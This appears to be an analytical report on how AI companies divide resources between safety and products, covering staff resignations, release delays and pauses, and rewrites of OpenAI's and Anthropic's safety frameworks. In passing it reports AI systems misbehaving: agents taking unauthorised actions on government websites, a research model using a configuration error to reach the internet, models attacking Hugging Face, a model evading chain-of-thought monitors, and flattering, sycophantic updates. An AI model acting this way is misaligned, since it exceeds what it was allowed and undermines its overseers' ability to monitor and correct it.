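Companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips, so some outsiders have counted their research papers instead. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts the 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse into nine approaches. Few or none dealt with the safety of many AI systems interacting, or with building systems that are safe by design. Delaney and colleagues did not expect commercial incentives to fill these gaps.

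In a broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues (2025) looked at five companies and six universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they classified 1,178, about one in eight, as safety or reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and gave less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use.

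These studies are useful for showing which topics companies publish little about, but they are a poor guide to effort because they count each paper once, whether it took one person a week or a large team six months and thousands of chips. The Superalignment team's December 2023 paper would have added one to the total whether the team had received 20% of OpenAI's computing power or 1%.

The share of papers about safety can also rise without any extra safety work. Suppose a laboratory publishes 20 safety papers and 180 others in a year, making safety 10% of the total. If it instead keeps 160 of the others secret to stop rivals copying them, safety makes up 50%. Secrecy can also lower the share, because a laboratory may have good reasons not to publish tests of whether its model can help build a weapon. Much of the work that matters most for a release, such as checking a safeguard the week before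 launch, never becomes a paper.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Research leaders make some large decisions themselves. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced, in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, that it would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. He gave technical reasons. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, but the team was making progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic had begun to use such tools to build monitors for its working systems, though they were not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

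Investor pressure is conceivable, because Anthropic's shares had begun trading exactly two weeks earlier and a monitor that works next year is more useful to a business than a theory that might be finished in ten years. But researchers who expect dangerous systems within a few years have their own reason to want results soon. Investors would also find it hard to pressure Chris Olah, the co-founder who leads this work.

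The change of direction is good evidence that the team has authority over its topics. Judging by Aghion and Tirole's model, this is the kind of authority a chief executive gives up most readily. A harder test would come if the interpretability team asked for chips that Anthropic had reserved for training the next Claude model.

### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 reached far more people than Leike's had. Coxon, who worked on the main training of models and not on a safety team, wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said his posts reached an audience of more than 100 million overnight. Neither company immediately replied to the agency's request for comment.

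Coxon's evidence is narrower than his conclusion. He had spent three years at the two companies but only four months at Anthropic. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not dismiss it as fake.

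The most informative response came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. This admission is credible because Hubinger had strong reason to protect his employer's reputation shortly before its listing. But he was describing the state of the science, and did not say that Anthropic had denied his team staff or chips.

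Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind would harm them too much. He was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Benton thought even holding progress at its present pace could help, but noted that companies might break competition law if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

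Three weeks later, David Robinson described daily work at OpenAI in more detail. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" from launch to launch that they rarely had a chance to consider larger changes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay by way of TechCrunch.

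He also criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to plan as the operators of nuclear power plants and busy airports do. At OpenAI, he never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. More chips would not give a team the time or the right people. A company could therefore keep a promise like the one to Superalignment and still leave its release staff overworked.

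OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. He listed improvements under way, including stronger security in test environments and more work with outside evaluators. His reply and Robinson's complaint can both be accurate, because an organisation may stop after a serious incident and still leave its staff too little time to prevent the next one.

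Robinson told Simon (2026) much the same about OpenAI's culture in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. He acknowledged in his essay that he had hired a public relations firm, which may make readers more cautious about his presentation but has little bearing on whether he had time to do his job.

### What criticism could cost

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a separation agreement that strictly barred them from disparaging the company. Under the agreement, as Kahn describes it, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned, if they criticised the company in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. The company told employees that they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign.

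Vox revealed these terms the week Leike resigned. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its exit papers, and that worried former employees could come to him.

The clause could deter criticism without being enforced. If a former researcher had $2 million in vested equity and thought one critical post carried a 5% chance of losing it, the expected cost of the post would be $100,000. Most people would keep quiet at that cost, whatever they had seen. The record of OpenAI before mid-2024 therefore probably contains less criticism from former staff than it otherwise would. Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing equity.

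Equity can also make a critic more credible if they give it up, as Coxon did. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested and told Mills he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as severely.

Employees can lose their jobs for what they tell outsiders. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people and said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

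Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) found no statement from the researchers in the coverage it reviewed. OpenAI did not disclose what information was allegedly leaked or who received it. Details of a security weakness could help an attacker if the recipient stored them carelessly, and almost any company would dismiss an employee for sharing them. If the information was about a danger that managers had ignored, the dismissals would look like punishment for a warning. The public evidence doesn't favour either account. Either way, remaining staff have become more likely to hesitate before consulting a colleague at another organisation, which is an ordinary part of safety research.

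### Whether to stay

In an open letter published by the newsletter Transformer on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that staff had real reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources.

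Bengio's advice would help most if the people who left were hard to replace and the companies slowed down without them. Leike and Sutskever were about as hard to replace as anyone at OpenAI, and the company dissolved their team and carried on. If many safety researchers left while colleagues who build more capable models stayed, the companies could end up working just as fast but less carefully. But researchers who leave can strengthen outside evaluators, as Benton hoped to do. Bengio also had an interest in recruiting, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and invited readers to join such efforts. A month earlier, Paul Christiano had made nearly the opposite choice by returning to OpenAI as a director of its Foundation.

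Other employees tried to change the rules without leaving. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Appealing to a government, rather than threatening their own board as OpenAI staff had in November 2023, made sense if the signatories believed, like Benton, that no company could realistically slow down alone. It also let their employers agree with the letter without giving safety teams more chips, staff or time.

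### Investor pressure or ordinary scarcity

Very few of these accounts blame an investor. Leike blamed the priority given to products, Coxon and Benton blamed the race between companies, and Robinson blamed the pace of launches and a lack of staff with the right experience. Bengio did say that shareholders and profit constrain chief executives, but he has never been responsible for allocating chips at OpenAI or Anthropic.

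Researchers may be unable to see investors' influence. They rarely attend meetings with investors, and a manager who turns down a request for chips need not explain which revenue target made the chips scarce. But Altman had told Murati, who took part in refusing Superalignment's requests, that Microsoft's money depended on a revenue target. It is therefore plausible that investors indirectly influenced the refusals, although neither her reported testimony nor Kahn's sources linked the target to a particular refusal.

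Safety teams would also have some requests for chips refused because of ordinary scarcity. Researchers want more chips than a company can supply, and even a nonprofit with no investors would have to choose between projects. Rivalry is a separate pressure. A chief executive who wants to reach AGI first may favour larger models over safety research even if the company's owners are in no hurry for profits. Google DeepMind's wealthy owner could relieve a shortage of money, but the lab's leaders could still be just as eager to beat OpenAI.

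Allocation records could help separate these causes. If investors were the main influence, safety teams' share of chips should have fallen as a revenue target or funding round approached and recovered once the money arrived. If chips were simply scarce, managers should have refused chips to other long-term research about as often as to alignment work. A shift of chips towards larger models soon after a competitor's launch would suggest rivalry.

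Most of Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's difficulties grew after November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence, which points to internal politics more than to a funding deadline. Microsoft still mattered indirectly, because the computing it supplied helped determine how many chips McGrew and Murati had to divide, but they and their colleagues reportedly made the decisions to refuse the safety team.

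## Decisions to release, delay or refuse

Decisions to release a model or hold it back leave a clearer public record than decisions about chips. The most useful cases are those where safety and revenue conflicted, because a company gives up very little by delaying a model nobody wanted to buy.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so the two companies formed a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important models before release. In the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting. The summary does not identify the enhancements, so readers cannot tell from it how much the missing approvals mattered.

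There is better evidence that Microsoft used GPT-4 without the joint board's approval in the test in India that Altman had not mentioned to OpenAI's directors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the test, then acknowledged that it had and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

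The India test is the clearest known case of an investor bypassing a safety check at an AI company. Microsoft didn't have to pressure anyone at OpenAI, because it already had the model and the computers to run it. The case of the GPT-4 enhancements shows a weakness inside OpenAI. Directors who believe that reviewers have approved a product have no reason to ask for another review, whether the chief executive misled them or was mistaken.

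### Less time for testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

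The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that safety staff had nine days to assess GPT-4o and worked 20-hour shifts. It also reported that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. But the safety report OpenAI published that August rated this ability as borderline medium, and its rules at the time allowed the release of medium-risk models. The evidence that OpenAI rushed is good, but it is less clear that its own rules should have stopped the release.

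Testing periods then seem to have become shorter still. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can save a lot of time in testing for known dangers, but it helps less with unexpected ones. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

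By its own account, OpenAI overruled a warning from some expert testers when it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the numerical tests looked good and users in a trial liked the update. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and wrote that launching it had been "the wrong call". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of mistake, because users' approval is easier to measure than a tester's unease.

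No investor asks for a faster launch in any of these accounts. The pressure to launch GPT-4o came from Google's conference, and Google has hurried too. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but even with a rich owner, Google's laboratory evidently felt some of the same urgency.

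### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. But a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

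Dario Amodei announced the refusal, and there is no public account of a board vote or of what Anthropic's safety researchers advised. The contract directly at stake was worth up to $200 million, about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce that year's revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic later warned prospective stockholders that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

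Reuters reported in March that several investors wanted Anthropic to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic kept both restrictions. Amazon and Google still promised it more money than ever in April, and the public bought its shares in November. Investors therefore disliked the conflict but did not make their investment conditional on ending it. They might have reacted differently if Anthropic had been growing slowly and needed cash at the time.

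The refusal also had commercial benefits. Claude topped Apple's chart of free apps in the United States within days, and a public stand on principle may help Anthropic recruit researchers. It is less clear how much the refusal protected the public, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump ordered the ban. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that the wording was as strict.

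### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access for defensive security work to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's leading public model at the time.

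Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. Its managers chose to impose it, so they could have lifted it without breaking a rule. The restriction probably cost Anthropic a lot of sales, though the company would have struggled to supply a model this expensive to run to everyone during a chip shortage. It was also striking publicity. The restriction could have been a sincere safety measure even if it cost Anthropic less than it appeared to.

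The partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, all of which invest in Anthropic, supply it or do both. They also maintain software that billions of people rely on, so they were sensible choices for a programme to repair security flaws. But this meant that the companies with the most financial influence over Anthropic were among the few with access to the model.

### OpenAI's delays and pauses in 2026

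OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its most capable models several times between July and October 2026. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in research environments where they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually resumed the work.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. It also voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

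Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, which gave safety researchers unusual priority for computing.

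OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the slowdown began. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI judged that better behaviour and stronger safeguards outweighed the added difficulty of checking the model's reasoning, and the release therefore met the company's own conditions.

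Anthropic responded differently to similar worries. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than three weeks later it disclosed that it, too, had temporarily paused some advanced training over concerns about rogue agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Both companies were expected to list on the stock market, so that prospect alone can't explain why OpenAI was the first to announce a pause.

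OpenAI paused training again on Friday 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that hours earlier the company had disclosed that its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. A more direct trigger for the pause than these incidents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026), was that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that September.

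The following Monday, OpenAI held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's tendency to take unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called this a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a choice not to release the model.

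OpenAI announced on 23 October, four weeks after the pause began, that it was resuming training with stronger isolation. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for both, appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The new version number does not show whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 or replaced it.

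The public evidence suggests that management made these decisions. A manager explained the delay of GPT-6.1, the concerns came from researchers, and OpenAI's leadership has the final say under the Preparedness Framework. Neither the company's August statement nor Beaumont's report mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could still have asked for a delay in private, or managers could have acted because they expected it to ask for one. The two delays that Zico Kolter described in court in May must have been earlier ones.

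Politics may have influenced the timing. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 the day before both its developer conference and a planned meeting between technology executives and Trump. It was also about to apologise to Australia for its models' access to four government agencies in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). A new incident that week would have been very damaging. But Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a delay was not an obvious way to please him.

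### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Who decided | What safety staff advised | Commercial cost of caution | Outcome | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | Unclear | Joint board approved one of three | Unknown | Altman told directors that all three had approval | Weak: summary of a journalist's account |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | Joint board had not reviewed it | A later test | Test went ahead | Good: Microsoft acknowledged it |
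| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | Some wanted more time | Launching after Google's conference | Released on schedule | Fair: unnamed staff, partly disputed |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | Some testers felt uneasy | Holding back an update users liked | Released, then withdrawn | Good: OpenAI admitted the mistake |
| Pentagon terms, February 2026 | Dario Amodei, publicly | Unknown | Contract worth up to $200 million, plus lost customers | Refused; still in court in October | Good: court records and prospectus |
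| Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | Lost sales and up to $100 million in free use | Restricted release | Fair: Anthropic's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI, under its framework | Tests suggested a Critical capability | "Great cost and delays", including related pauses | Released after 27 days | Fair: OpenAI's own account |
| Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Four weeks of frontier training | Resumed on 23 October | Fair: OpenAI's account and press reports |
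| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Apparently management | Researchers raised concerns | A postponed launch | Held back; GPT-6.2 followed | Fair: statement by a senior manager |

Most of the cautious decisions fit the earlier prediction that companies dependent on outside money will delay models fairly often but rarely cancel them. OpenAI's interruptions lasted weeks, and even Mythos went to some customers. The Pentagon refusal is the main exception, because Anthropic kept to it for months despite potentially serious consequences. Its revenue was growing quickly at the time, and several companies were competing to supply it with chips.

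No investor in the table blocked a delay. Microsoft's test in India is the only case in which an investor itself bypassed a safety check, and it happened when OpenAI depended most on Microsoft. Competition appears as a factor more often, most clearly in the launch of GPT-4o.

### Decisions that leave no record

Nine well-known decisions are a poor sample of the hundreds that these companies make. Companies announce restraint when it reflects well on them or when customers would notice a missing product. Employees tend to talk to journalists about concessions that angered them. Outsiders are unlikely to hear about it when a researcher informally persuades a manager to drop a risky feature, or agrees to skip a test to meet a launch date.

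At a hypothetical company, safety staff object to 100 planned releases and prevail in 60 cases. If the company announces five of those 60 and unhappy employees reveal ten of the other 40, safety staff will appear to have prevailed a third of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Different disclosure habits could just as easily make the public figure too high.

Some unannounced decisions become public by accident. Kolter described the committee's delays because Musk had sued OpenAI. Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. Most people learned of this only after ChatGPT had made the delay look commercially costly, when Anthropic had good reason to publicize it.

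### A public register of decisions

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies start recording these decisions and publish a summary of each. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that can still make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act.

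Under the proposal, a company would first publish a map of who can stop a training run, a release or an AI agent already at work, who can override that person, and who must be told about an override. Before acting on an important decision, it would then record in a register who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would add the result afterwards. The public would learn who was responsible, whether anyone had objected and what happened. The evidence and the objectors' names would stay with an independent supervisor, so junior staff could object without being publicly identified.

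Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Companies would state in advance which checks they must finish before the next step. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until July. A company that builds quickly could train another model in that time.

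Publication is meant to be only the first step. Later, a contract would give outside supervisors the power to stop certain actions, and a fund shared by several companies would pay them. Eventually, a law would make the arrangement binding. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that this access does not let evaluators stop anything. The researchers would accept a company's honest statement that it has never used or tested its power to stop a model, and they care more about how many decisions changed after someone objected than about the number of halts.

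That number would greatly reduce the selection problem, because it would include both the arguments that safety staff won quietly and those they lost. In the invented example, readers would see 100 objections instead of 15. A register would still miss plans that managers dropped because they expected an objection. Until an independent supervisor exists, the company would keep the register itself and choose which decisions were important enough to include.

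Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that companies will try to manipulate the figures, that some records would reveal security weaknesses, and that people who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. They support the proposal with 50 older practices, from refereeing to bank supervision, but they chose the examples themselves, and most come from fields that change more slowly than AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they have a stake in the idea because they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

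They also argue that investors' capital will keep AI companies from slowing down. OpenAI's pauses show that this claim is too strong, at least for interruptions of a few weeks. A longer halt would depend more on money. The proposed map would show who has the authority to stop a model, but not the revenue targets, minimum payments and cancellation terms that determine whether the company could afford to let that person use that authority. Companies could publish this information beside the map.

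## How written safety promises have changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for making safety decisions, though no AI company publishes a register of the decisions themselves. Both companies have since rewritten their rules, so anyone can compare the versions and see which promises lasted as they became harder to keep.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit without investors. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to individual agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

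Every condition in OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a rival depends on OpenAI's own judgment. Its leaders would have to conclude that the rival was close to building AGI, had the right values and was careful enough, and they would be admitting that they had lost. Keeping the promise has also become far more expensive. In 2018 OpenAI could have sent its researchers to help. Today it would still owe money on its computing contracts, and its investors would lose most of what they paid for.

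OpenAI's directors came close to this scenario in November 2023, when they discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, although it isn't clear that they had the Charter in mind. Competition authorities would now examine any such merger, and an agreement that merely stopped one leading company from competing with another would probably be illegal in the United States. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed five principles that guide its work, beginning with "democratization". It is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the Charter's clause.

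### Two versions of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI released the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after the board crisis, and replaced it in April 2025.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself |
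| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards first |
| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is high or lower | A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development, which stops until OpenAI has specified them |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No exception | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on conditions |

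OpenAI dropped persuasion because it preferred to handle the risk through its rules for users and model behaviour. This is defensible, since influence campaigns are easier to detect in use than in a laboratory test. But GPT-4o had come closer to the release limit in persuasion than in any other category, so the change removed a rule that could have held back a popular chatbot. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. He pointed out that it no longer promised to test specially fine-tuned versions of most models, which can reveal abilities that the ordinary version does not show.

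The clause on rivals lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes imply. Still, if every company promises only to be somewhat more careful than the least careful one, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

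The 2025 text had its first real test in August 2026 with Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical. The company did not invoke the clause on rivals. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already revising the rules by then. A company that changes a rule while a model is subject to it may be learning from experience or adjusting the rule to suit the model. On 1 September OpenAI still applied the existing definition of Critical, which counts slightly in its favour.

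### How Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place.

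Anthropic's early revisions to its safety policy mostly loosened details. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and the level it considered dangerous. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. That May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from many users bypassing the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it, as it first put ASL-3 safeguards into operation that same month.

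These changes left the basic rule in place. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the danger thresholds or already had the ASL-3 safeguards. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 ended the broader commitment to pause. The table compares the earlier versions with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

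| Subject | 2023 to 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its leading rivals are demonstrably safe and it has not matched them |
| Rivals | An exception for extreme emergencies; from 2024, for any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Stronger safeguards depend on what rivals do |
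| Protecting models from theft by states | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that automates research | A full argument that risks are acceptable, starting with a model that can replace an entry-level researcher | A similar argument recommended to the industry, at a much higher threshold |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | An overall Risk Report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

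Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models had passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study had not settled the question, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and the research organisation RAND had described the strongest security standard Anthropic had considered as "currently not possible".

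In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report another reason Anthropic's staff gave for the change. Crossing a threshold could have triggered a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. When keeping a promise would seriously hurt a company, the promise can therefore bias the measurements that are supposed to trigger it.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it went ahead. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas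 an alarming report may not. They note that Anthropic let people believe the old commitment was firmer than its exceptions allowed, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, but it made none. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are "not hard commitments". Anthropic says there that such work needs support because it "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", a rare admission in a company's own policy that safety teams compete with the business for resources.

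### Who applies the new rules at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on any resulting plans for development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report afterwards. They must approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that, given rivals' models, it would add little to the risk.

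This gives the trust more authority than Anthropic's prospectus suggests, because the trustees could refuse to approve the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use. But the right covers a report published a few times a year, not each release, and the board can change the policy after consulting the trust. The trust also has less influence over the board than its four seats imply. The Associated Press reported that the trust cannot appoint or remove one of those four directors without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders were expected to control.

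Anthropic has also kept adjusting what triggers its promises to delay. It published four versions of its policy in the first 29 months and five in the four and a half months from 24 February 2026. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. In July it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI doing the research. It reasoned that a steady trend may well continue rather than accelerate. Its models could therefore do most of its research without triggering the promises, short of replacing the whole staff.

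### What Anthropic tells investors

A prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue over what it contains. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed its balancing duty as a public benefit corporation but did not promise that its mission would always come first.

Anthropic's IPO filing was frank about danger, with 69,800 of its 240,000 words describing risks, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also conceded that its safeguards were incomplete, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan adds that Claude increasingly performs the company's safety research, that newer models are better at concealing their objectives, and that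 Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". There may be no insurer able to cover a catastrophe.

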